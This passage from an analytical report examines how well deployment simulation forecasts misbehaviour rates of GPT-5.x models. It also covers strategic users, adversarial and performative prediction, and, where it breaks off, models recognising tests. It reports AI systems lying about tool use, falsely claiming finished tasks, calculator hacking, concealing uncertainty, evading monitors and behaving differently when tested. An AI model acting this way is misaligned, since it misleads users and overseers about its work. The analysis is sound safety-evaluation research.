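The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, API access, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe ordinary chat and may not hold for a product that another company builds on the same model.

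Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will stay where it was under the previous release. The other uses OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so the team fitted an equation for each kind of disallowed content to convert test scores into real rates:

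$$\log(\text{real rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{test failure rate}) + \beta.$$

Each line has two coefficients and is fitted to only three points, one for each earlier release. For help with non-violent crime, the earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the difficult prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed on none. Because zero has no logarithm, the team adjusted it slightly, and then had to extend the line far below its lowest point. The forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 11.4.

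### Direction and size of the changes

Anyone deciding whether to release a model first needs to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult-prompt tests in 7. When smaller changes are included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult-prompt tests in 16.

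Three of the six cases that the difficult-prompt tests got wrong concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so the tests could not predict any change. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the tests in seven. Extremist replies are also so rare that chance strongly affects the measured rates. Rates of 2.0 and 0.8 per 100,000 in samples of 200,000 correspond to about four and two replies.

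Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast. Simulation was correct in all four, and the tests were correct in two. In a short online summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the overall 92% success rate to the GPT-5.4 study, but that figure pools all three forecasts.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 and a result of 20 give an error of 2, as does the reverse. The median error was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that.

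Across all 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, so forecasts can have a high correlation even if they miss changes between releases. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

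Overall, simulation did not forecast a new release's misbehaviour rates better than the previous release's rates did. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66) on the planned test, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases that later occurred. Three behaviours influenced this result most.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, real |
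|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and simulation predicted this almost exactly. That success roughly offsets its error on invented facts, whose rate it predicted would halve. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, and this one error accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two methods.

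Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where rates changed more. It was more accurate than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But this comparison favours simulation by construction, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group.

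A company deciding whether to release a model knows only which misbehaviour rates are forecast to change. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's real rate for eight behaviours. Five of the real rates moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) rose when simulation had predicted a large fall. A safety team would least want this kind of error, because it makes a worsening model look as if it is improving.

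Simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated search of the simulated replies found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it ran this search, so the result is weaker evidence than a discovery before release would have been. After GPT-5.4's release, a similar search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the search detects anything that appears at least ten times, the team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

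### Hate and harassment over four releases

The published rates let us compare several forecasts by hand. Here are the real rates per 100,000 replies for two kinds of content:

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |

Suppose that GPT-5.4 has not been released yet. If the releases are exchangeable, their order carries no information, and a natural forecast is the average of the first three. Because the errors are ratios, the geometric mean is the appropriate average. For hate, it is

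$$(11.4 \times 38.0 \times 17.8)^{1/3} = 19.8,$$

and the error is $39.0/19.8 = 1.97$. An analyst who thinks that recent releases are more informative would use GPT-5.2's rate of 17.8 instead, with an error of 2.19. Simulation forecast 25.1, an error of 1.55.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Hate | Error | Harassment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of three releases | 19.8 | 1.97 | 50.1 | 1.26 |
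| GPT-5.2's rate | 17.8 | 2.19 | 56.0 | 1.13 |
| Simulation | 25.1 | 1.55 | 36.5 | 1.74 |
| Simulation, rescaled | 31.2 | 1.25 | 54.4 | 1.17 |

For harassment, the order is reversed, with the previous rate forecasting best and simulation worst. Either example alone would give the wrong impression of the method.

The last row uses one more piece of information. The team also simulated GPT-5.2, whose real rates were known. For harassment, its simulated rate was 37.6 and its real rate 56.0, so the simulation was finding only about two-thirds of the harassment that occurred. If it misses the same share for GPT-5.4, we can correct for this by multiplying the old real rate by the simulated change:

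$$56.0 \times \frac{36.5}{37.6} = 54.4.$$

This resembles the way a hospital recalibrates a risk model with its own past outcomes. It also helps explain why simulation predicts whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself. To predict the direction, the team compares two simulated rates, and any error that affects both equally cancels out.

Rescaling does not reliably improve the forecasts, though. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, it reduces the typical error only from 1.48 to 1.39. It helps in four cases, hurts in four and makes no difference in one. It was also calculated after the results were known, so it would need a test on a later release.

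The same figures give a reason to doubt that releases are exchangeable. If they were, the fourth release would have an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three for each kind of content. GPT-5.4, the fourth release, fell outside it for eight of the nine kinds, five above and three below. Help with non-violent crime and self-harm became rarer with every release, while graphic violence became more common. Some margins are tiny, such as the one for hate, where GPT-5.4 scored 39.0 against a previous maximum of 38.0. The nine results are also not independent, because they come from the same four models, and three past releases are too few for an analyst to tell a trend from chance.

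### What the team fixed in advance, and what it changed

A forecast is more convincing if its makers could not have adjusted it to fit the result. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests, but the record has several complications.

They filed the first version on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release, but *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* gives the release date as 5 March. The study's schedule is consistent with 5 March, since measurements began on 12 March, seven days after release. The discrepancy matters little because none of the measured conversations had taken place by 6 March.

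After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The real conversations already existed by then, but no one on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the forecasts were blind. They came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

Once the team had seen the results, it found two mistakes. An error in the code had made the difficult-prompt forecasts worse than they should have been. GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts had also been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate forecast look bad. Both mistakes had favoured simulation. The June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues shows how the comparisons changed:

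| Version | Closer than the previous rate | p | Closer than difficult-prompt tests | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team says it should not count as confirmation because the corrections came after the results. The advantage over difficult-prompt tests is therefore plausible but not established, and no version shows an advantage over the previous rate.

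OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 5 March, contains an even earlier set of forecasts. It forecast 20.1 hateful replies per 100,000, down from 27.1 for GPT-5.2, but the later study found that the real rate more than doubled. Four kinds of disallowed content with comparable data changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The card predicted the direction correctly for one of them, extremism, while the April forecasts did so for all four.

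The two sets aren't strictly comparable. The card seems to set simulated replies from GPT-5.4 against real ones from GPT-5.2, so any flaw in the simulation looks like a change in the model. The card's figure of 27.1 for GPT-5.2 also differs from the study's 17.8, so the samples or the grading must have differed. OpenAI used the card's forecasts mainly to check for very large increases. Even so, these were the forecasts the company had at release, and they predicted the direction of change much less accurately than the published success rate suggests.

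### Imperfect simulation and changed traffic

A simulated rate can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. After release, the team could measure each source of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect simulation}}.$$

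The last factor compares the same model on simulated and real conversations of the same kind. It would be 1 if the simulation were perfect.

The two errors can partly cancel, so a small overall error doesn't prove that either one is small. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000. Replaying current conversations gives 20, a factor of 2 too low, because the simulation misses half the cases. Replaying older conversations gives 30, which is 1.5 times higher, because users then asked for more of this content. The forecast of 30 is therefore off by a factor of only 1.33.

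For the largest errors, imperfect simulation mattered more than changed traffic. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changed traffic can explain at most that much of the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The simulation accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since replaced it.

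This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a company can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask. But the finding comes from a single pair of releases, and the two models were similar products used a few weeks apart. The team warns that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For instance, the first model with access to users' email would have kinds of conversations that don't appear in any earlier traffic.

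### Weeks within a release

Treating a release as one group assumes that its misbehaviour rate stays constant. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. For a typical misbehaviour, rates varied more within a release than between one release and the next. The opposite held for the quarter of behaviours with the largest variation.

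Some of the weekly variation probably comes from changes OpenAI made to the product. For example, OpenAI updates ChatGPT's system prompt without releasing a new model. A group defined by model release may therefore contain several slightly different systems.

Chance must also contribute to the variation between weeks. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over their seven weeks, each week would contain about five hateful replies. A count of five has a standard error of about 45%, so some weeks would show twice the rate of others even if nothing had changed. Weekly rates are much more reliable for more common behaviours, such as presenting invented facts.

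The team had sampled conversations from the whole life of each old release, hoping a longer window would cover more kinds of use. It now thinks the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. More recent data could also improve the previous-rate forecast, which used an average over about seven weeks. A fair comparison would give both methods the same recent data.

### Coding agents and later releases

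Simulation is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and online services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the company wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. The second model could look up the original conversation, the code as it stood on that date, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asked which was real. When the second model had none of these resources, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50%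 expected from guessing.

Simulated and real misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 were similar, with differences that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". This is stronger evidence of accuracy than realistic endings, because a simulation could look convincing and still leave out the rare events that lead a model to misbehave. The study also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but doesn't compare them with the rates later seen in actual use.

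OpenAI has continued to forecast ordinary chat behaviour. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. It called the method experimental because simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 still differed, sometimes considerably. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation software so much since then, so the fifth step of the method was missing for GPT-5.5. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old software and graders until it has checked its forecasts.

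The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance could explain them. This test measures only the simulation factor, not the accuracy of a forecast for a new model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the card compares two simulations so that errors common to both can cancel. It forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful mental-health replies will fall by about 40%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if p was below 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With ten categories, this would produce one false alarm on average, so one of the two predicted changes could easily be due to chance.

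Simulations have since become part of safety testing for coding agents. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with that model and found about half as many serious warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is reliable only if the grader detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell deliberate deception from a mistake. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from such evidence) than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the drop in warnings could therefore be due to the grader missing more misbehaviour.

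### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. WildChat offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 if they agreed to have their chats published. The chats were two to three years old when OpenAI replayed them. In terms of the four assumptions, this test measures how much accuracy a forecast loses when the held-out group clearly isn't exchangeable with the data behind the forecast.

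Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those in real use. Forecasts from these replies had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That is too unreliable for a decision about a single kind of misbehaviour.

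Some forecasts have much larger errors than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study with five models, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Forecasts with this much error can do little more than distinguish very common problems from very rare ones.

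WildChat exposed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. The behaviour came from the new model, so old chats could trigger it even though the models that originally answered them had never done it. Old chats would not reveal a fault that appears only in response to new kinds of request.

Outside researchers also lack access to the models' private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deceptive behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The effect varied by behaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

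Because WildChat is public, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 of the chats and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ranking these 11 by their WildChat results gave almost the same order as ranking them by their Petri scores (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may reveal how a model behaves when much is at stake, or both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as inventing facts. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The judge may also favour models from its own company, and neither ranking was checked against real misbehaviour rates at the other companies.

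Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six agent-related behaviours, including lying about tools, claiming to have finished a task and calculator hacking. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this figure, since Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6 across eight deceptive behaviours that include these six. But the chats are clearly a poor match for agent work. About two-thirds contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with many tools are much less common than in OpenAI's coding product, so forecasts from WildChat could be even less accurate for coding agents.

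## Users who change their behaviour in response to the system

OpenAI assumes that people will bring a new model much the same conversations as they brought the old one. This is less likely to hold for strategic users, who change their inputs or behaviour in response to how a system acts. Attackers do this, and so do job applicants who add keywords to a CV to get past a screening program.

### Four reasons for a change in traffic

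| Reason | Example | Are old and new groups exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift unrelated to the system | A news story prompts a burst of medical questions | Yes, if such events come at random. No, if there is a trend |
| Users choose among deployments | People who want harmful help move to the product that refuses least | Possibly, but the average no longer describes what these people experience |
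| Users alter inputs to get past a rule | Spammers reword their messages once a filter blocks them | No, if the old data came from people who did not face the rule |
| The release itself changes the traffic | A model that can read email attracts requests about email | No, because the old data come from before the release |

Exchangeability can hold even when users choose between deployments. If thirteen deployments are open at once and users can move freely between them, any of the thirteen could be the one that attracts misuse. But if a company measures twelve and then opens another, the new one may attract people whom the first twelve turned away, and the earlier data include no comparable case.

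Altered inputs are a problem when the rule is new, or when users have only just worked out an old one. If users of every past deployment knew the same rule for equally long, the logs already include the tricks they learned, and the next deployment may well resemble the past ones.

A chart of monthly traffic may look the same in all four cases. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses part of this problem, detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions. A company can also give a new model to a random half of its customers. Suppose risky requests rise from 1% to 3% of traffic in that half and from 1% to 2% in the other. One percentage point of the larger rise is then due to the release and the other to unrelated drift, as long as users don't move or share tips between the halves.

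### From the Lucas critique to performative prediction

Economists studied this problem before computer scientists did. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past data can't predict the effects of a new economic policy, because people will adjust their decisions to it. The model may still forecast well while the policy stays the same. This is now known as the Lucas critique. Similarly, an AI company might find that accounts more than a year old are rarely misused and relax its checks on them. People who want to misuse the system would then have a reason to buy old accounts, and the pattern that justified the change could disappear.

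Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wrote in *Adversarial Classification* that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume the process producing the data is independent of what the analyst does. Spammers and fraudsters violate this assumption by actively trying to evade detection, so a classifier's performance can fall quickly after release. Dalvi and colleagues therefore modelled classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

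Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied people who want a favourable decision about matters such as work, education or health. In their game, a player called Jury designs a classifier, and a player called Contestant may alter an input before Jury classifies it. Jury tries to classify the original input correctly, on the assumption that Contestant plays a best response. This is the change that brings the greatest benefit after subtracting its cost:

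$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\,u(x') - c(x, x')\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $u(x')$ is how much Contestant values the decision that $x'$ would receive, and $c(x, x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$.

For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants. The first normally makes 1 phone call a month, the second makes 2, and so on up to 100. Those who normally make at least 50 will repay a loan, and the others won't. Each would make up to 20 extra calls a month to get a loan. If the lender requires 50 calls, the best response for someone who normally makes 35 is to make 15 more. Someone who normally makes 25 would need 25 more, so they change nothing. The table counts loans to people who won't repay and refusals of people who would.

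| Calls required | Errors if nobody adapts | Errors after applicants adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the lender has ten branches with this same pattern. A test on records from before the rule, leaving out one branch at a time, would rank 50 as the best requirement and 70 as the worst. The ranking would be the same for every branch left out, but it would be the reverse of the correct ranking once the rule was in force.

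Retraining helps only partly. When the requirement is 50 calls, 21 people in the new records made exactly 50 and only one of them repays, so the lender raises the requirement to 51. The same thing happens at 51, and the requirement rises step by step to 60. At that point, 21 people make exactly 60 calls, and 11 of them repay. Raising the requirement to 61 would appear to increase the errors from 10 to 11, so the lender stops.

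A rule of 60 is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best rule for the data that it produces itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced this term in *Performative Prediction*. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data when rule $\theta$ is in use and $\ell$ is the loss, or error, on one case, a stable rule satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

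The best rule overall instead minimises $\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$, where the data change along with the rule. In the example, the best rule is 70, which produces no errors. The lender can't discover this from records collected at 60, which suggest that 70 would produce 20 errors. At a stable point, leaving out recent weeks one at a time gives the right error rate for the current rule but can give a badly wrong error rate for a different rule.

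Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data change little enough when the model changes. The stable model is then also close to the best one. If the data change a lot, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that stable models can be far from the best and develop methods that search for the best one directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to slow retraining down so that the model doesn't change too much between rounds.

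These results assume that a model produces the same distribution of data whenever a company deploys it. An attacker who keeps learning about an unchanged detector violates that assumption.

### Misuse that moves to the weakest deployment

The twelve deployments in the earlier example have an average of 10.75 failures per 10,000 replies. This is the rate that misusers would meet if they spread themselves evenly and if their requests failed as often as the replies that the company checked. If they all move to the weakest deployment, the rate becomes 30 per 10,000. Someone who makes 100 independent tries there gets at least one harmful reply with a probability of

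$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{100} \approx 26\%,$$

compared with about 10% for someone who picks a deployment at random.

The company's overall figures would hardly show this. If misusers send 1% of all requests and move to the weakest deployment while everyone else stays spread out, the rate for misusers nearly triples, but the overall rate rises only from 10.75 to 10.94.

The choice between an average and a worst case also affects what the company should fix. Halving the failure rates of its six best deployments would cut the average to 9.25 per 10,000 but would not hinder misusers at the weakest one. Reducing the weakest deployment's rate from 30 to 10 per 10,000 would cut the average by about the same amount, to 9.08, and misusers would have to switch to the next-weakest deployment, at 18 per 10,000. Their chance of success in 100 tries would fall from 26% to 16%.

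A strategic user needs only one weak deployment, so the worst case can be a problem even if all the deployments are exchangeable, and adding more deployments never improves it. A thirteenth deployment has only a 1 in 13 chance of being the worst so far, but if the company doubles its deployments from 12 to 24, there is an even chance that the worst is a new one. Leave-one-group-out results are still useful here, as long as the company reports the highest rate as well as the mean.

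However, misusers may not know which deployment is weakest. A person who makes 100 tries at each of the twelve deployments can expect 0.3 harmful replies from the weakest and 0.18 from the next weakest, which is too few to tell them apart. The rate of 30 therefore applies to people who share their results or have some other clue, such as a product's reputation for refusing little. If only half of the misusers move to the weakest deployment, their average rate is about 20.

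The same calculation applies to kinds of input within one deployment. An attacker who knew that the best Gemini probe missed far more attacks rewritten as stories than known jailbreaks would favour the stories. Attackers who can adapt have often beaten defences that passed tests on fixed sets of attacks.

### Inputs that no earlier deployment received

So far the failure rates have stayed the same while users changed their behaviour. If users invent a new kind of input, the rates can change too, and the guarantees for a new deployment may no longer hold.

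Those guarantees depend on $\Gamma$, the limit on how much more or less common any kind of deployment may become. For twelve deployments, the probability is $12/(12+\Gamma^2)$. Suppose a new kind of request spreads until half of all future deployments receive some of these requests.

| Share of past deployments that received it | Smallest possible $\Gamma$ | Guarantee that the next rate is at most 30 |
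|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 32% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.005% |
| None | No finite value | None |

In the last row, the old share is zero, so no value of $\Gamma$ is large enough to bound the ratio of the new share to the old one. This holds whether the new requests are half of a deployment's traffic or one message in a thousand, because $\Gamma$ compares whole deployments, and the old population could not have produced a log with even a few messages of an entirely new kind.

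This does not mean that the failure rate will rise, because the model may handle the new requests perfectly well. The old deployments simply provide no guarantee that it will. If the company is willing to assume that new requests will make up at most 1% of replies, and that the rest of the traffic fails at a rate of at most 30 per 10,000, it can still work out a limit. In the worst case every reply to a new request is a failure, and the total is

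$$0.99 \times 30 + 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \approx 130 \text{ per } 10{,}000.$$

To get a tighter limit, the company has to test the new requests themselves.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how people respond to a prediction rule when money depends on it. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded their phone use, imitating digital lenders that offer small loans based on such data. These lenders already have trouble with manipulation. The paper quotes a 2015 news report about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

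The experiment had three main steps.

1. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment, so they had no reason to change their behaviour. The researchers used these weeks to learn how phone use relates to characteristics such as income and intelligence.
2. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
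3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high-income earner. Some participants knew only the goal. Others also saw the rule and a calculator for working out their payment.

Under the standard rule for predicting income, users earned about 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, lost 0.40 cents for each outgoing text and gained a little for each incoming text. The rule used the behaviours that best predicted income when nobody had a reason to change them.

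The strategy-robust rule also accounted for how people would change their behaviour once they knew the rule. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour, and a change of $d$ units costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, the person does best by changing $d = \beta/c$ units. At the estimated costs, the standard rule should lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call. The strategy-robust rule therefore reduced the deduction for outgoing texts to 0.11 cents, gave incoming texts no weight and kept most of the payment for calls.

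The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) difference between what participants received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, across all characteristics tested.

| Conditions | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, with no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

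Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The strategy-robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the standard rule had when kept secret. The standard rule was slightly better on data from ordinary weeks, so leaving out one group of participants at a time in those weeks would probably have favoured it. With disclosure it was worse by $0.51, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The participants' reaction in Kenya thus reversed the comparison between the two rules, whereas in the lottery study by Andrews and colleagues the comparison between two methods held under a shift that made forecasts for either one unreliable.

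Secrecy did help. When participants didn't know the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. But the experiment kept the rule secret better than a company could, because real users learn from earlier attempts. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later received a secret challenge about the same characteristic.

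Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so even the best rule predicted them poorly. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance. The researchers' model of behaviour also predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64. For the strategy-robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The model was therefore better at choosing between the rules than at forecasting the standard rule's error.

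Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a standard rule that a policymaker keeps retraining. They chose the settings to show a large effect.

| Rule | Squared error on its training data | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Retraining alternates between two bad rules here, because each new rule fits behaviour that users are about to change again. The training error looks acceptable throughout.

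Government programmes provide evidence over longer periods. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a poverty index whose scores shifted so far in a decade that almost the whole population qualified for welfare. If scores shift in every region together, leaving out one region at a time can give steady results each year and still miss the change.

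### What past data can still support

Past data is still useful despite these examples, because many attackers copy what others have posted, and copied attacks take time to spread. In the 2023 jailbreak data, weekly retraining kept the miss rate at 0.3%. Suppose ten people use a new attack in its first week and 990 use it later. A detector that learns the attack after a week can stop up to 99% of its uses. That is a good result for spam or insults, but much less reassuring if one success could do serious damage, because the first ten uses still get through. Retraining may also fail against attackers who keep a working attack to themselves, since the company may never get an example to learn from.

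The difficulty of changing one's behaviour also limits manipulation. Participants in Kenya could easily send fewer texts, but it was harder to change how many calls they received. A company can therefore base decisions on signals that are hard to fake. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, derive manipulation-proof predictions for cases where the difficulty of changing behaviour is known and takes certain forms. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to guess how participants would respond to incentives. The difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty measured in the experiment.

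The effort it takes to change behaviour also differs between people and can fall over time. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. In the loan example, a requirement of 70 calls produces no errors as long as nobody makes more than 20 extra calls. If applicants become willing to make 30 extra calls, ten people who won't repay get loans. This kind of deterrence may work less well against attacks on language models. Each loan applicant has to make the extra calls, but once one person has written a prompt that works, others can copy it with almost no effort.

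A company can also study how users reacted to earlier releases by treating each before-and-after pair as one group, as Andrews and colleagues suggest. Here is an invented example with six past releases and failure rates per 10,000 replies:

| Release | Test before release | Three months after release | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 1.5 |
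| E | 30 | 33 | 1.1 |
| F | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |

A seventh release has a rate of 8 in its test. If the seven pairs are exchangeable, there is at least a 6/7 (86%) chance that the new ratio is no higher than 2.5, and therefore that the rate after three months is no higher than 20. The rates after release alone would give a limit of 36 with the same probability. The pairs give a lower limit here because they use the new release's own test result. They also include users' reactions, which a test before release can't measure.

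The company has to measure every release after the same interval, because users who have had three months to learn are not comparable with users who have had a week. It also needs a fair number of releases. OpenAI's study has only three pairs of forecast and outcome, which allow a guarantee of at most 75%.

Pairs are most convincing for routine changes. Some economists answer Lucas similarly, arguing that most policy decisions apply a rule that changes slowly, if at all, so past data already reflect how people respond to them. A company that updates its detector every month has many examples of how users react to an update, but none of how they react to the first model that can send payments.

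Attackers may also carry what they learn from one release to the next. If they do, later pairs will tend to have higher ratios than earlier ones. The company can look for this trend, but six releases are too few to rule it out.

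## Models that can tell a test from real use

A language model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test, much as attackers and loan applicants change theirs once they know how a system will respond. This ability or tendency to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. It is a particular problem for leave-one-group-out validation because, if all the groups are tests, the held-out group is a test too.

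### Why a held-out test is still a test

The argument has three premises:

1. Every group in the rotation is a test suite.
2. The model recognises nearly all the suites as tests and seldom mistakes real use for one.
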